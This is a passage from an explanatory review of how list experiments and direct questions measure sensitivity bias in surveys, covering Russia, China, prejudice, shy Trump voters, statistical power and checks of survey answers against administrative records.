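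Subtracting the placebo gap from Putin's gives a rough estimate of the remaining sensitivity bias. It is about zero in 2015 and March 2021, and about seven points in June 2022 with lists of names. The 2022 figure has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the experiments can't rule out a sizeable bias after the invasion of Ukraine. Frye and colleagues aren't certain either, but they find it more plausible that Putin was roughly as popular as the polls suggested. But if deflation also lowered the estimates for Navalny, his true support was higher than people admitted, which is what fear of the state would produce.

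Artificial deflation lowers list estimates, so it exaggerates overreporting and hides underreporting. The −8 points for criticism may therefore be better evidence of fear than the +14.2 points for support, even though the interval around the −8 is less impressive.

Another widely reported gap is in Russian support for the war. In *Solid support or secret dissent?*, Chapkovski and Schaub (2022) compared a direct question with a list experiment in an online sample of 3,000 Russians. According to Ridl's *On the harmfulness of Russian polls*, they found 68% support for the armed forces' actions with the direct question and 53% with the list. The 15-point gap is close to the average for authoritarian governments, but also to the gap Frye and colleagues found for Castro a few months later. The comparison with Castro is imperfect because Frye and colleagues interviewed people face to face. They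 cite another study, with online samples, in which the list estimate for Putin was too high instead of too low.

What people tell pollsters can change without a change in how much they hide. *Endogenous Popularity* reports experiments in four Russian surveys that gave people different information about how popular Putin was. The information changed how many said they supported him, and list experiments indicated that the changes were sincere. People may follow what they think is the majority because it persuades them, rather than because they fear standing out.

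In China, the gaps differ greatly from study to study. The political scientist Wenfang Tang included a list experiment in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) reports that his experiment found distrust of the central government only 4 points higher than the direct question did. The paper's own experiment found gaps of 5 to 14 points. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) found an average gap of 28.5 points.

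Carter and colleagues ran online surveys in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people and quotas to match the census. When asked directly, about 95% said they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, but the list estimates were 65% to 70%. Between 85% and 89% agreed directly that China's system of government is better than any other they could think of, but the list estimates were just over 50%. Carter and colleagues treat the list estimates as upper limits on true support, because some respondents may have feared online surveillance even with a list.

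Careless answering is unlikely to explain all of this. People who pick a number at random average 1.5 on a list of three items and 2 on a list of four, so a sample made up entirely of them would produce an estimate of 50%. About 60% of the sample would have to answer that way to lower Xi's support from 94% to 67%. Artificial deflation is harder to dismiss, since it produced gaps of more than 20 points for harmless names in Russia.

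Their result on protest needs more caution. The list experiments suggest that nearly 40% of Chinese citizens would not join a protest because they fear the consequences, compared with 8% when asked directly. That 8% is a share of the people who had already said they wouldn't protest, so it is about 5% of all respondents. People answering the direct question also had to choose between fear and support for the government's policies as their reason. The lists covered the two reasons in separate experiments, so somebody who felt both could include fear in their count without denying support. Some of the difference must therefore come from the wording.

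Differences within the Chinese results only partly fit the four conditions. The gap was smaller for the statement that named Xi than for the vaguer one about the system of government, although criticizing Xi is presumably more dangerous. Ethnic differences fit better. Han respondents expressed slightly less support for Xi than minorities did when asked directly, but about 20 points more in the lists. Minorities suffer more repression, so they have more reason to pretend.

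### Why do lists find so little hidden prejudice?

Prejudice seems to meet all four conditions. A respondent can think of the interviewer, knows that the interviewer will hear the answer, can guess that the interviewer prefers a tolerant answer, and may feel ashamed to give any other. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find so little bias. They suggest either that people report their prejudices honestly, at least on the narrow questions researchers have asked, or that the list experiment doesn't protect respondents as well as it should.

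In one set of American experiments, about 40% of people said openly that legal marriage for gay couples made them angry or irritated. A view that so many people admit to can't have seemed very risky to express. In an experiment that Lax and colleagues published in 2016, the direct and list estimates on same-sex marriage were close, at 57.0% and 60.2%.

Surveys on prejudice may also show little bias partly because most had no interviewer, which may have removed one of the conditions for bias. Of the 37 experiments in which researchers expected people to underreport prejudice, 26 were online and four used questionnaires that people filled in themselves. The other seven used telephone interviewers. By contrast, all 19 vote-buying experiments and 20 of the 21 on support for authoritarian governments took place face to face. Blair and colleagues can't separate the effect of the subject from that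 of the survey method because the two overlap so much.

The unexpected positive average for racial prejudice, +3.8, depends heavily on one large experiment about whether Barack Obama is a Muslim. When asked directly, 27.6% of respondents said he is, compared with an estimated 18.5% in the list experiment. This belief is at best an indirect measure of racial prejudice, and the other eight experiments average about +2.

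There are also strong reasons to doubt the list method. If people hide a prejudice from themselves, neither format will reveal it and the gap between them will be zero. The estimates can also depend on small details of the list. The American experiments on anger about gay marriage used eight versions, which differed in length, in the choice of harmless items and in whether the sensitive item was about anger or irritation. The list estimates ranged from 19% to 58%, while the direct answers were 38% and 41%, so an average gap near zero tells us little about the bias.

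Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, describe a more specific way a list can fail. In 2020 they asked 1,965 Spaniards online how many groups on a list they felt antipathy towards. The control list named labour unionists, multimillionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the longer list added immigrants. The average count rose from 2.183 to 2.308, which implies that 12.4% felt antipathy towards immigrants. When asked directly, 15.9% said they did, so people seemed to exaggerate their prejudice slightly.

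The result differed by respondents' politics. Among people in the centre and on the right, the list estimate was about 8 points higher than the direct one, as expected if some were hiding hostility. Among people on the left, the list estimate was −11% and the direct one was 5%. The share of people who dislike immigrants can't be negative, so unless this was chance, adding immigrants to the list must have made some left-wing respondents count fewer of the other groups.

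Rinken and colleagues suggest that these respondents wanted to show that they weren't prejudiced. The secrecy that is supposed to reassure prejudiced people makes this difficult. Suppose that a woman dislikes drug dealers, gamblers and multimillionaires but not immigrants. Her honest answer is three, but three could also mean that she dislikes immigrants and two of the other groups. If she badly wants to avoid that impression, she may say one or two instead, which the researchers call strategic response error.

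A few such respondents can hide a real bias in the rest of the sample. If the left's true figure were the 5% from the direct question, the list estimate for the whole sample would be about 20% instead of 12.4%, and the apparent overreporting of 3.4 points would become underreporting of about 4 points. This is an illustration more than a finding, because the negative estimate for the left is statistically significant only at the 90% level and the researchers noticed the pattern after running the experiment. The experiment passed the usual test for design effects, which suggests the test can miss the problem.

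Rinken and colleagues also note that Ehler and colleagues' meta-analysis found disappointing results for lists on highly sensitive items. If honesty fully explained the prejudice results, we would not expect lists to do worse on more sensitive subjects. The near-zero averages are therefore better evidence that lists detect little hidden prejudice than that little exists. They do count against the idea that a large share of people hide prejudice only from interviewers and would reveal it when a list protected them.

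### "Shy" Trump voters

Before the 2016 American presidential election, polls underestimated Donald Trump's support in several important states. One popular explanation was that some of his voters were too embarrassed to tell pollsters they supported him. This resembles the worry that people hide their prejudice in surveys, because many people associated Trump with unacceptable views on race and gender.

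*Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?* (Coppock 2017) used an online survey of 5,290 American adults from early September 2016 to test whether people hid their support for Trump. When asked directly, 32.5% said they would vote for him. Later in the survey, a list experiment asked people how many items on a list they would vote for, such as a higher minimum wage or a ban on assault weapons. For some respondents, the list also included Trump. The average count was 1.548 without Trump and 1.843 with him, which implies that 29.6% supported him. *Errata on Coppock (2017)* puts the list estimate 3.0 points below the direct one, with a standard error of 3.3 points for the difference. The data are therefore hard to reconcile with underreporting of more than about 4 points.

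Coppock also analyzed separately the people who hadn't named Trump, since any shy supporters must be among them. The list estimate of Trump support in this group was 3.3%, which is about 2% of the whole sample and not distinguishable from zero. No group of voters stood out as hiding support. Among people with postgraduate degrees, who might have been especially embarrassed to support Trump, the list estimate was 10.9%, lower than the direct estimate of 25.8%.

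The list failed Aronow and colleagues' check on people who answer yes directly. The list estimate of Trump support among his open supporters should have been 100%, but it was 85.7%, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps some supporters miscounted, or some people who said they supported Trump didn't mean it. If the list missed the same proportion of all Trump supporters, the corrected estimate would be about 34.5%, or two points above the direct figure. Even then, shy supporters would be too few to explain errors of four to six points in the states that mattered most.

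Coppock's survey was online, so it provides little evidence about telephone polls, where a live interviewer hears the answer. During the primaries, the pollster Kyle Dropp found a gap of about six points between live and online polls of Trump's support, though it narrowed during the general election campaign. Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016* suggests that some Trump supporters may have hidden their support by naming neither Trump nor Hillary Clinton, as more than 20% of respondents did in two Cornell University surveys that October. But about 30% of Coppock's sample also named neither candidate, and there was little sign of hidden support in the list experiment among those who hadn't named Trump.

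Polls underestimated support for Trump again in 2020. *The Shy Respondent and Propensity to Participate in Surveys* reports that a review by the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the pollsters' professional body, didn't attribute the error to reluctance to admit supporting him. The reviewers thought it plausible that Trump's supporters were less willing to take part in polls, but they couldn't test this without knowing how the people who refused had voted. A list experiment can't detect such a difference either, because people who don't take the survey never see the list.

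## What can a small average conceal?

The average bias can be 3.5 points even if the bias on a particular question is much larger, or if a third or more of the people who hold an unpopular view deny it. Most list experiments are too small to detect a moderate bias. The bias also varies greatly between questions, and biases in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. When few people hold a view, 3.5 points can be a large share of them. Researchers disagree about whether unpublished experiments make the averages too high or too low.

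### How large must a bias be for a study to detect it?

A list experiment gives a much noisier estimate than a direct question, and Blair and colleagues work out by how much. The variance of a direct estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is r(1 − r)/(N − 1), where r is the share of the N respondents who say yes. For a list experiment that gives each list to half the sample, the variance is

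[π(1 − π) + 4 Var(Y(0)) + 4 Cov(Y(0), Z)] / (N − 1)

Across the collected experiments, the variance of a person's count of the harmless items, Y(0), averaged 0.75, and its covariance with the true answer to the sensitive item, Z, averaged 0.025. If half the population holds the sensitive view, the numerator for the list experiment is 0.25 + 3.00 + 0.10 = 3.35. If 40% admit to the view when asked directly, the numerator for the direct question is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, about one-fourteenth as large. With 2,000 respondents, the standard errors are 4.09 points for the list and 1.10 points for the direct question.

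Nearly all of this noise (3.00 out of 3.35) comes from the harmless items. People differ in how many of these items apply to them, and each list goes to only half the sample, so chance differences between the halves easily hide the effect of the sensitive item.

The choice between the two methods is therefore a trade-off between bias and variance. One way to compare them is the mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the squared standard error. If the list's assumptions hold, it has no bias, and with 2,000 respondents the two methods do equally well when

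δ² + 1.10² = 4.09²

The solution is 3.94 points, the break-even figure that *Errata* confirms.

Showing that a bias exists is harder than estimating prevalence well, because the bias is measured as the gap between two estimates, and both are noisy. The standard error of that gap is about 6.0 points with 1,000 respondents and 4.2 with 2,000. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level, the true bias must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Blair and colleagues find that with 1,000 respondents the bias must exceed 16 points. The table applies the same standard errors and 5% test to other cases.

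| True bias | Chance of detecting it with 1,000 respondents | With 2,000 | With 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 points | 9% | 13% | 26% |
| 10 points | 39% | 66% | 96% |
| 16 points | 76% | 97% | Over 99% |

A list experiment with 1,000 respondents would miss a bias of 10 points more often than it would detect it. A researcher would need about 23,000 respondents to have an 80% chance of detecting the average bias of 3.5 points. So when a single list experiment of ordinary size finds no significant bias, that is very weak evidence against a moderate one.

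Only 59 of the 264 experiments in the collection were large enough both to estimate prevalence better than a direct question would and to reliably demonstrate a bias. Another 107 were large enough only to improve the estimate.

Researchers can reduce the noise with a double list experiment, which halves the variance, or by choosing the harmless items carefully, which cuts it by 40% to 55%. With a double list and 2,000 respondents, the smallest bias that a study would detect 80% of the time falls from about 12 points to about 9. But Junkermann and colleagues found that double lists, though more precise, seemed to do worse than ordinary ones at shifting answers in the expected direction. The largest reduction in variance, 88%, came from a study that built a ballot measure's official vote totals into its estimate, and no such totals exist for private opinions about AI.

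Pooling also reduces noise, but only where there are many experiments. The interval for the average across all 196 underreporting experiments runs from −5 to −2 points, which excludes anything near −10. The averages for single subjects rest on five to 21 experiments each, so their intervals are much wider. For prejudice against gay and lesbian people, the interval runs from −8 to +6. An average near zero with an interval that wide doesn't show that people answered honestly, so Blair and colleagues rule out only averages as large as 10 or 15 points on most subjects, and somewhat smaller biases could still matter a great deal.

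### How often is the bias much larger than the average?

Even a perfectly known average would say little about the next question. For the underreporting experiments, the average is −3.5 points and the 95% predictive interval runs from −26 to +19. If the true biases follow a normal distribution, that interval spans 2 × 1.96 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is 45 / 3.92 ≈ 11.5 points. The chance that people underreport a new item by at least 10 points is then the area of the bell curve below

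(−10 + 3.5) / 11.5 = −0.57

which is about 29%. For at least 20 points, the cut-off is −1.43 and the chance is about 8%. These odds apply to a new question that researchers suspect people of answering falsely, and that resembles the ones in the collection.

The normal curve is an approximation, but it fits the middle of the distribution well. It implies that half of the biases lie between about −11 and +4, which matches the 50% predictive interval that Blair and colleagues report. It may fit the tails less well, since a few extreme results could have widened the whole curve.

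The same method gives different odds for different subjects. Each row after the first is based on only 9 to 19 experiments, so the percentages are rough.

| Subject | Average bias (points) | Standard deviation (points) | Chance of underreporting by 10 points or more | By 20 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All underreporting experiments | −3.5 | 11.5 | 29% | 8% |
| Criticism of authoritarian governments | −8 | 12.0 | 43% | 16% |
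| Vote buying | −8.4 | 8.4 | 42% | 8% |
| Prejudice against gay and lesbian people | −1.0 | 10.7 | 20% | 4% |
| Religious prejudice | −1 | 5.4 | 5% | Under 1% |
| Racial prejudice | +3.8 | 4.6 | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Two subjects can have the same average sensitivity bias but differ in how likely a large bias is. The average is about one point for both religious prejudice and prejudice against gay and lesbian people, but a bias of 10 points or more is four times as likely for prejudice against gay and lesbian people.

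The odds of a large gap are higher in other collections of estimates. Across all 303 estimates that Junkermann and colleagues pooled, the average was 8.5 points, with a predictive interval of −11 to +28. Using the normal approximation, that implies a 44% chance of a gap of at least 10 points in the expected direction and a 12% chance of at least 20. They also calculated that sampling error explains less than 10% of the variation between estimates.

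Real variation between estimates need not be variation in honesty, however, because some lists work badly. Kuhn and Vivyan (2021), in *The Misreporting Trade-Off Between List Experiments and Direct Questions in Practice*, show how careless answers can distort a list estimate in either direction. If a share λ of respondents answer carelessly, and everyone else answers truthfully, the list estimate will on average be

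(1 − λ)π + λg

where g is the difference between the careless respondents' average counts on the long and short lists. Suppose that the true prevalence is 20% and 15% of people are careless. If they pick numbers at random, g is 0.5 and the estimate is 24.5%. If they always say "two", whatever the list, g is zero and the estimate is 17%. A researcher who compared these estimates with honest direct answers would find underreporting of 4.5 points in the first case and overreporting of 3 points in the second, although nobody had hidden anything. The usual diagnostic checks don't reliably catch such errors. Both of Kuhn and Vivyan's own experiments passed them, and only a comparison with official voting records revealed the problem.

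Errors like these seem to have widened the spread. The normal approximation implies a 38% chance that people overreport something researchers expected them to hide, and a 12% chance that they do so by at least 10 points. People may sometimes boast of things that a researcher considers shameful, but it is hard to believe they do so this often. The placebo experiments in Russia found gaps of 9 to 22 points for harmless names, which shows how large the errors can be.

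Suppose that faults in the lists alone would give the gaps a standard deviation of 8 points. Variances add, so the true biases would have a standard deviation of √(11.5² − 8²), or about 8.3 points. The chance of underreporting by at least 10 points would fall from 29% to a little over 20%, and the chance of at least 20 points from 8% to about 2%. The 8 points is a guess, but the calculation shows that correcting for method error lowers the chance of very large biases proportionally much more than the chance of moderate ones. With or without the correction, a bias of 10 points on a suspect question would not be unusual.

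### Opposite biases can cancel

A comparison of direct and list estimates measures only the net bias, so false denials and false claims can offset each other.

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 engineers whether they are worried about AI risk, and half of them are. Five hundred work among colleagues who find such worry silly, and 50 of the 250 worried engineers there say they aren't worried. The other 500 work among alarmed colleagues, and 50 of the 250 unworried engineers there say they are worried. The direct question and a perfect list experiment would both give 50%, so the measured bias would be zero even though 100 answers are false.

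Hatz and Randahl (2024), in *When Sensitivity Bias Varies Across Subgroups*, simulated this problem, which they call non-uniform polarity. Each simulated survey had 2,000 respondents in two groups. People in group A wanted to hide that they had a trait, while people in group B wanted to hide that they didn't. The true prevalence was 25% in both groups. They varied the size of group B from zero to half the sample and ran each version 1,000 times. The estimated bias shrank quickly towards zero even when group B was fairly small.

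A small group can have this effect because of how many people in it are in a position to lie. Only 25% of group A has the trait to deny, whereas 75% of group B lacks it and could falsely claim it. Suppose that 40% of the people with a reason to lie do so. The bias is then −10 points in group A and +30 points in group B. If group B makes up a quarter of the sample, the total is

0.75 × (−10) + 0.25 × 30 = 0

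and 15% of all respondents have given a false answer. The setup is extreme, as Hatz and Randahl acknowledge, because three-quarters of group B lack a trait that their own group expects. If only a quarter of each group departed from its group's norm, the two groups would have to be about the same size to cancel out.

In these simulations the list itself worked properly. The simple difference between the long and short lists gave the right prevalence, as did a more elaborate statistical model that used only the list answers. Estimates that combined the list with the direct answers were usually too high. Aronow and colleagues designed a combined estimator that counts every direct "yes" as true and uses the list only to find hidden cases among people who say no. It is more precise, but it assumes that nobody falsely claims the trait. In the example with 40% lying, it would put the prevalence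 at 32.5% instead of 25%.

Their check on people who say yes directly would fail too, because only 70% of those people in the example have the trait and the check requires 100%. Hatz and Randahl found that the check consistently signalled a problem once group B reached about a quarter of the sample. But the result doesn't show which assumption failed, so a researcher might blame the list and discard a sound experiment.

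Estimating the bias separately for each group could reveal what an average conceals, but it requires very large samples. According to Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 2,000 respondents has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in prevalence between two groups only if that difference is more than 20 percentage points. With 3,000 respondents, the difference must still be 18 points. Comparing biases between groups is at least as demanding. Researchers also have to know which groups to compare. They can easily ask about party or religion, but people may not know or say what their colleagues would think of their views on AI.

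So far there is little evidence that this happens in real surveys. Hatz and Randahl cite several studies in which the bias seems to differ by party, education or gender, but none of the differences is large enough to show that two groups lie in opposite directions. Still, when an opinion divides people into camps, a net bias near zero doesn't by itself show that both camps are answering honestly.

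### A few points can be a large share of a small minority

A bias in percentage points is a share of everyone in the survey, but people who ask about hidden dissent usually want to know what share of the dissenters hide their view. The earlier formula, δ = (1 − π) × FPR − π × FNR, converts one into the other. It comes from subtracting π from the share who say yes when asked directly, which is π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR.

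If nobody falsely claims the view, the first term is zero, and the false negative rate is the shortfall divided by the prevalence. A shortfall of 3.5 points then means that 35% of holders deny the view if 10% of people hold it, but 7% if 50% do.

| True prevalence | Share who say yes directly | Share of holders who deny the view | Share of "no" answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5% | 70% | 3.6% |
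| 10% | 6.5% | 35% | 3.7% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 46.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 80% | 76.5% | 4.4% | 14.9% |

The last column gives the chance that somebody who says no is hiding the view, for which Aronow and colleagues provide a general formula. When a view is rare, this chance stays low even if most holders hide it, because far more people are saying no truthfully. If 5% of a profession dissents and 70% of the dissenters deny it, 96% of those who deny dissenting are telling the truth, so an outsider would have little reason to suspect any particular one of them.

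Rarity also limits how large a shortfall can be. If 4% of people hold a view, a direct question can't understate its prevalence by more than 4 points, even if every one of them lies. A small gap on a rare view therefore doesn't show that the people who hold it are open about it. If 35% of holders denied their view, the bias would be −1.75 points at a prevalence of 5% and −17.5 points at 50%. Some of the spread in bias between subjects could therefore reflect how common the views are.

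False claims complicate the conversion. They may be rare, but where a view is uncommon there are many people who could make them. In the Swiss survey that Wolter and Diekmann ran with an online panel, between 1.8% and 3% of people who answered directly claimed to have had one of two rare tropical diseases or an organ transplant. Hardly anybody in the sample can have had any of them. The figures fell to between 0.7% and 1.6% when the researchers left out people who had rushed through the questionnaire, so carelessness explains a good part of it. If 2% of non-holders say yes by mistake and the shortfall is still 3.5 points, the share of holders who deny a view that 10% hold is not 35% but

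(0.9 × 2 + 3.5) / 10 = 53%

For a view that half of the population holds, the same mistakes raise the figure only from 7% to 9%.

Careless answers to the list have the opposite effect and can make honest people look secretive. Ahlquist (2017), in *List Experiment Design, Non-Strategic Respondent Error, and Item Count Technique Estimators*, points out that the rarer the sensitive trait, the more such errors affect the result. Suppose that 5% of people hold a view and all of them admit it when asked directly, but 10% of the sample answers the list at random. Kuhn and Vivyan's formula then gives a list estimate of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 9.5%. The researcher would wrongly conclude that almost half of the people with this view had hidden it (4.5 of every 9.5). If only 5% of respondents were careless but always gave the highest number available, the estimate would be 9.75%. If the true prevalence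 were 50%, random answering wouldn't change the estimate.

A single list experiment can't reliably show how many holders of a rare view hide it, even if nobody answers carelessly. Suppose 10% of people hold a view. The gap between the direct and list estimates is zero if they all admit it and 10 points if they all deny it, but the standard error of the list estimate with 2,000 respondents is about 4 points. Even if every holder denied it, the estimated bias would fall short of statistical significance about three times in ten. Distinguishing a false negative rate of 20% from one of 50% requires measuring a difference of 3 points, which is smaller than the standard error.

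We therefore can't convert the pooled average of −3.5 points into a typical rate of hiding without knowing how common the views were. The average could reflect modest hiding of common views, extensive hiding of rare ones, or some careless counting and little hiding.

### What might the unpublished studies show?

*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) defines publication bias as occurring when statistically significant results are more likely to be published than insignificant results from research of the same quality. If editors reject insignificant results, or researchers don't submit them, published studies will overstate the size of effects.

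List experiments seem especially vulnerable to publication bias because they are noisy. With 1,000 respondents and a true bias of 3.5 points, only gaps of about 12 points or more are significant, and the significant gaps in the expected direction would average between 14 and 15. A literature containing only such results would exaggerate the bias fourfold. Blair and colleagues heard from many scholars who had "not found anything" with a list experiment and never tried to publish it. If selective publication has inflated the average estimate, the true average is closer to zero than −3.5 points.

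The filter can't have been nearly that strict, since a collection of only significant results could hardly average 3.5 points. Blair and colleagues, whose collection includes some unpublished work, doubt that anyone can infer the direction of the remaining distortion. Some researchers want to show that people are hiding something, but others, as in the study of shy Trump voters, have a theory that predicts no hiding and would welcome a null result. Many mainly wanted to know how common something was, or how groups differed, so the gap may not have determined whether they published. There was also a second filter, because Blair and colleagues could obtain both estimates for only 285 of the 487 experiments they found.

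Hatz and Randahl worry about a different kind of missing study. Researchers who find no gap, or a gap in the wrong direction, may decide that their list experiment has failed and abandon the paper. If opposite biases cancelled out in these experiments, including them would bring the average gap closer to zero, even though they would be evidence of considerably more concealment. Experiments that failed their design checks are probably missing too, and Blair and colleagues say that a large number of them would change their view of how well the method works.

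Ehler and colleagues found no evidence that publication bias had inflated their average. Their tests, which Junkermann and colleagues describe in an earlier presentation of the same project, check whether smaller and noisier studies report larger gaps. One test found no significant relationship (p = 0.44), and another estimated that no studies were missing. A third found a weak but significant correlation of −0.1, which on the usual reading means that noisier studies had slightly smaller gaps, the reverse of what publication bias produces. These results are mildly reassuring about the usual concern that studies with small gaps go unpublished. They don't address cancellation, which can produce a gap of zero in experiments of any size.

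Unpublished experiments could change the average, but probably not by enough to make it large. Suppose there are 100 more underreporting experiments beyond the 196, and give every experiment equal weight. If the missing ones had an average gap of zero, the overall average would fall from 3.5 points to 2.3. If they averaged 10 points of underreporting, it would rise to 5.7. To raise it to 10 points, they would have to average about 23 points, and few researchers would leave results that striking unpublished.

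## What do surveys show when the true answers are known?

When researchers can check survey answers against records, they often find that many of the people with something to hide deny it. In Uganda, 85% of firms that had evaded tax said they hadn't. But in most of the surveys that researchers have checked, the bias is just a few points, usually because few respondents had anything to deny. That is consistent with an average bias of 3.5 points. The checks cast more doubt on the indirect questions than on that average. In several studies, list experiments and randomized response were no more accurate than a direct question, and many of the extra "guilty" people they seemed to detect were innocent.

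### How often do people deny what the records show?

Bursztyn and colleagues' 2025 review includes only studies in which researchers could compare individual answers with the truth. Official totals weren't enough, because people who take surveys may differ from the rest of the population, and a total can't show who answered falsely. The studies cover crime, economic circumstances, education, health, moral behaviour and voting. Researchers checked answers against evidence such as tax registers, electoral rolls and blood tests for smoking.

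The table shows the surveys with a known false negative rate. It leaves out an experiment that compared what people said they would do with what they did. The sensitive answer is always the embarrassing one, such as not having voted.

| Sensitive answer | True share | Share giving it when asked directly | Bias in points | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaded business tax, Uganda | 43% | 9% | −34 | 85% |
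| Cheated in an online prediction game | 24% | 2% | −22 | 90% |
| Smokes, female soldiers | 26% | 19% | −7 | 33% |
| Has no tertiary education, Norway | 63% | 57% | −6 | 12% |
| Did not vote, Norway, 1969–2021 | 14% | 11% | −3 | 26% |
| Did not vote, London, 2017 | 13% | 11% | −2 | 27% |
| Did not vote, New Zealand, 2017 | 6% | 4% | −2 | 29% |
| Smoked during pregnancy, Norway | 15% | 13% | −2 | 18% |
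| Not vaccinated against Covid, Québec | 33% | 31% | −2 | 8% |
| Cheated in an online dice game | 4% | 4% | 0 | 29% |

Survey answers can match the records closely overall even when many of the people with something to hide lie. In Norway, 96% of answers about voting agreed with the register, but 86% of respondents had voted and so had no reason to lie. About a quarter of the nonvoters claimed to have voted. The survey therefore measures turnout well but is a poor guide to whether a particular nonvoter will admit to not voting.

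The two cheating results come from Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*. They recruited 6,505 people in the United States through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks and gave them a chance to win $2. In the prediction game, people privately guessed the result of a die roll, rolled an on-screen die and reported whether they had been right. Nobody could catch an individual cheat, but only one guess in six should be correct, so if 41% claim to have guessed right, about 24% have cheated. In the other game, people won by rolling a six, and the website recorded every roll.

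Later in the survey, the researchers asked people whether they had reported their result honestly. The cheats had already lied to the same researchers for $2, so they may be more willing to lie than most people, and the 90% may not apply to others. The 29% for the dice game is based on only about 15 cheats.

In the studies of tax evasion, smoking and the dice game, the false negative rate (false denials) is roughly 15 to 30 times the false positive rate (false confessions). Bursztyn and colleagues take this imbalance as evidence that people deliberately hide embarrassing facts, because random mistakes would go in both directions.

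But honest mistakes can also go mostly one way. *Validating measurement approaches for sensitive topics with administrative tax data in Uganda* (Dietrich, Markhof and Vincent, 2023) registered two outcomes for the Ugandan study: whether firms met national tax filing requirements and whether they met the requirements for a municipal trade licence. An owner who doesn't know that a licence has lapsed will sincerely deny breaking the rules. But according to *Lies in disguise* (Markhof, Dietrich and Vincent, 2025), interviewers spoke to the person who knew most about the firm's taxes in 87% of cases and read everyone a standard explanation of the rules. The results also held after accounting for tax knowledge. So ignorance probably doesn't explain most of the denials, but some of the 85% may not be lies.

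Some of the other gaps in the review are even more likely to come from mistakes. For example, Canadian adults reported 49 minutes of physical activity when motion sensors recorded 23, and few people would know the right number.

Again leaving out the experiment on intentions, the review contains 14 direct yes-or-no questions for which the true answer could be yes for some respondents and no for others. The median bias, ignoring its direction, is about 2.5 points. Eleven of the 14 biases are 7 points or smaller, and the other three, between 22 and 34 points, raise the mean to 8.6. This isn't a representative sample of surveys, since researchers can only check questions for which they have records. Still, the results look much like those of the list experiments, with mostly small biases and a few very large ones.

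Some surveys sampled only people known to have a sensitive trait, and many of them did not admit to it. Only 25% of people who had committed social security fraud admitted it to an interviewer. In other samples, 58% of convicted offenders admitted to a conviction, and 71% of people who had gone bankrupt in the past year said so. The bias would be much smaller in a survey of the general population, because most respondents would not have the trait.

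### Do list experiments get closer to the truth?

A list experiment hides each person's answer, so researchers can't tell whether a particular respondent lied. Kuhn and Vivyan therefore used electoral rolls to sort respondents into voters and nonvoters, then calculated a separate list estimate for each group. A perfect list experiment would estimate nonvoting at 100% among nonvoters and 0% among voters. Any shortfall among nonvoters is the false negative rate, and anything above zero among voters is the false positive rate.

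They did this for 3,455 people in New Zealand and 3,189 in London after the 2017 elections, although they couldn't find everyone in London on the rolls. Markhof and colleagues used the same method to study tax evasion in Uganda. According to Bursztyn and colleagues, only these two research teams have checked list experiments against individual records.

| Survey | Format | False negative rate | False positive rate | Share of respondents classified correctly |
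|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not voting, New Zealand | Direct | 29% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Not voting, New Zealand | List | 39% | 7.5% | 91% |
| Not voting, London | Direct | 27% | 1.5% | 95% |
| Not voting, London | List | 43% | 7.9% | 87% |
| Tax evasion, Uganda | Direct | 85% | 5% | 60% |
| Tax evasion, Uganda | List | 75% | 16% | 59% |
| Tax evasion, Uganda | Randomized response | 65% | 27% | 57% |

On turnout, the list experiments did worse than direct questions. They didn't detectably reduce false claims of having voted, and they counted more voters as nonvoters. The evidence on false claims is weak because the samples contained few nonvoters. In New Zealand, the 95% confidence interval for the list's false negative rate runs from 6% to 73%, so the list could have been much better or much worse than the direct question. The evidence that overall accuracy fell is stronger, because the confidence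 intervals for the drops of 7 points in New Zealand and 8 in London both exclude zero.

In Uganda, the indirect questions led some evaders to admit evasion, but they also labelled many more compliant firms as evaders. None of the formats did much better than simply assuming that every firm complied, which was true of 57% of them. The direct question was right 60% of the time, and randomized response 57%.

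The false positive rates in the table are percentages of innocent respondents. Kuhn and Vivyan use this definition, as do Markhof and colleagues and the appendix to Bursztyn and colleagues' review. But a footnote in that review divides the false reports by all firms that report evasion, which gives the share of apparent evaders who are innocent. For the Ugandan surveys, that share would be about 31% with the direct question and 46% with the list, compared with false positive rates of 5% and 16%.

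The review's numbers fit the appendix's definition, although the review gives the list's false positive rate as about 18% in its text and 16% in its table. The 16% figure fits better with the overall list estimate that 20% of firms evaded tax. The review also labels its voting rows "non-voting" but treats voting as the behaviour of interest, so it lists the 26% of Norwegian nonvoters who claimed to have voted as false positives. They count as false negatives here because not voting is the sensitive answer.

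### Why isn't a higher estimate always better?

When researchers have no records to check answers against, they usually judge an indirect question by whether it finds more of an embarrassing behaviour than a direct question does, which is known as the "more is better" assumption. Kuhn and Vivyan report that, by this standard, list experiments significantly outperformed direct questions in 63% of 48 comparisons. Höglinger and Jann point out that a better method must give a higher estimate if people underreport, but that a higher estimate can also have other causes.

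An indirect estimate can be higher because more guilty people admit something or because the method counts more innocent people as guilty. With D for the direct question and I for the indirect one, the difference between the two estimates is

π × (FNR_D − FNR_I) + (1 − π) × (FPR_I − FPR_D)

For the Ugandan list experiment, this is

0.43 × (85 − 75) + 0.57 × (16 − 5) = 4.3 + 6.3 = 10.6 points

The list estimate included 11 extra firms in every 100, but only about four of those 11 were real evaders. Randomized response was the least accurate format, yet a researcher who assumed that higher estimates are better would have preferred it because it gave the highest one, 30%.

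The true figure was 43% and the direct question found 9%, so somebody who only wants to know how common evasion is might still prefer the 30%. But the indirect questions got closer partly because they made errors that happened to offset the evaders' denials, and they would have done much worse if evasion had been rare. If 5% of firms had evaded tax and the error rates had been the same, the direct question would have given 5.5%, which is almost right even though 85% of evaders denied it. The list would have given about 16%, more than three times the true share.

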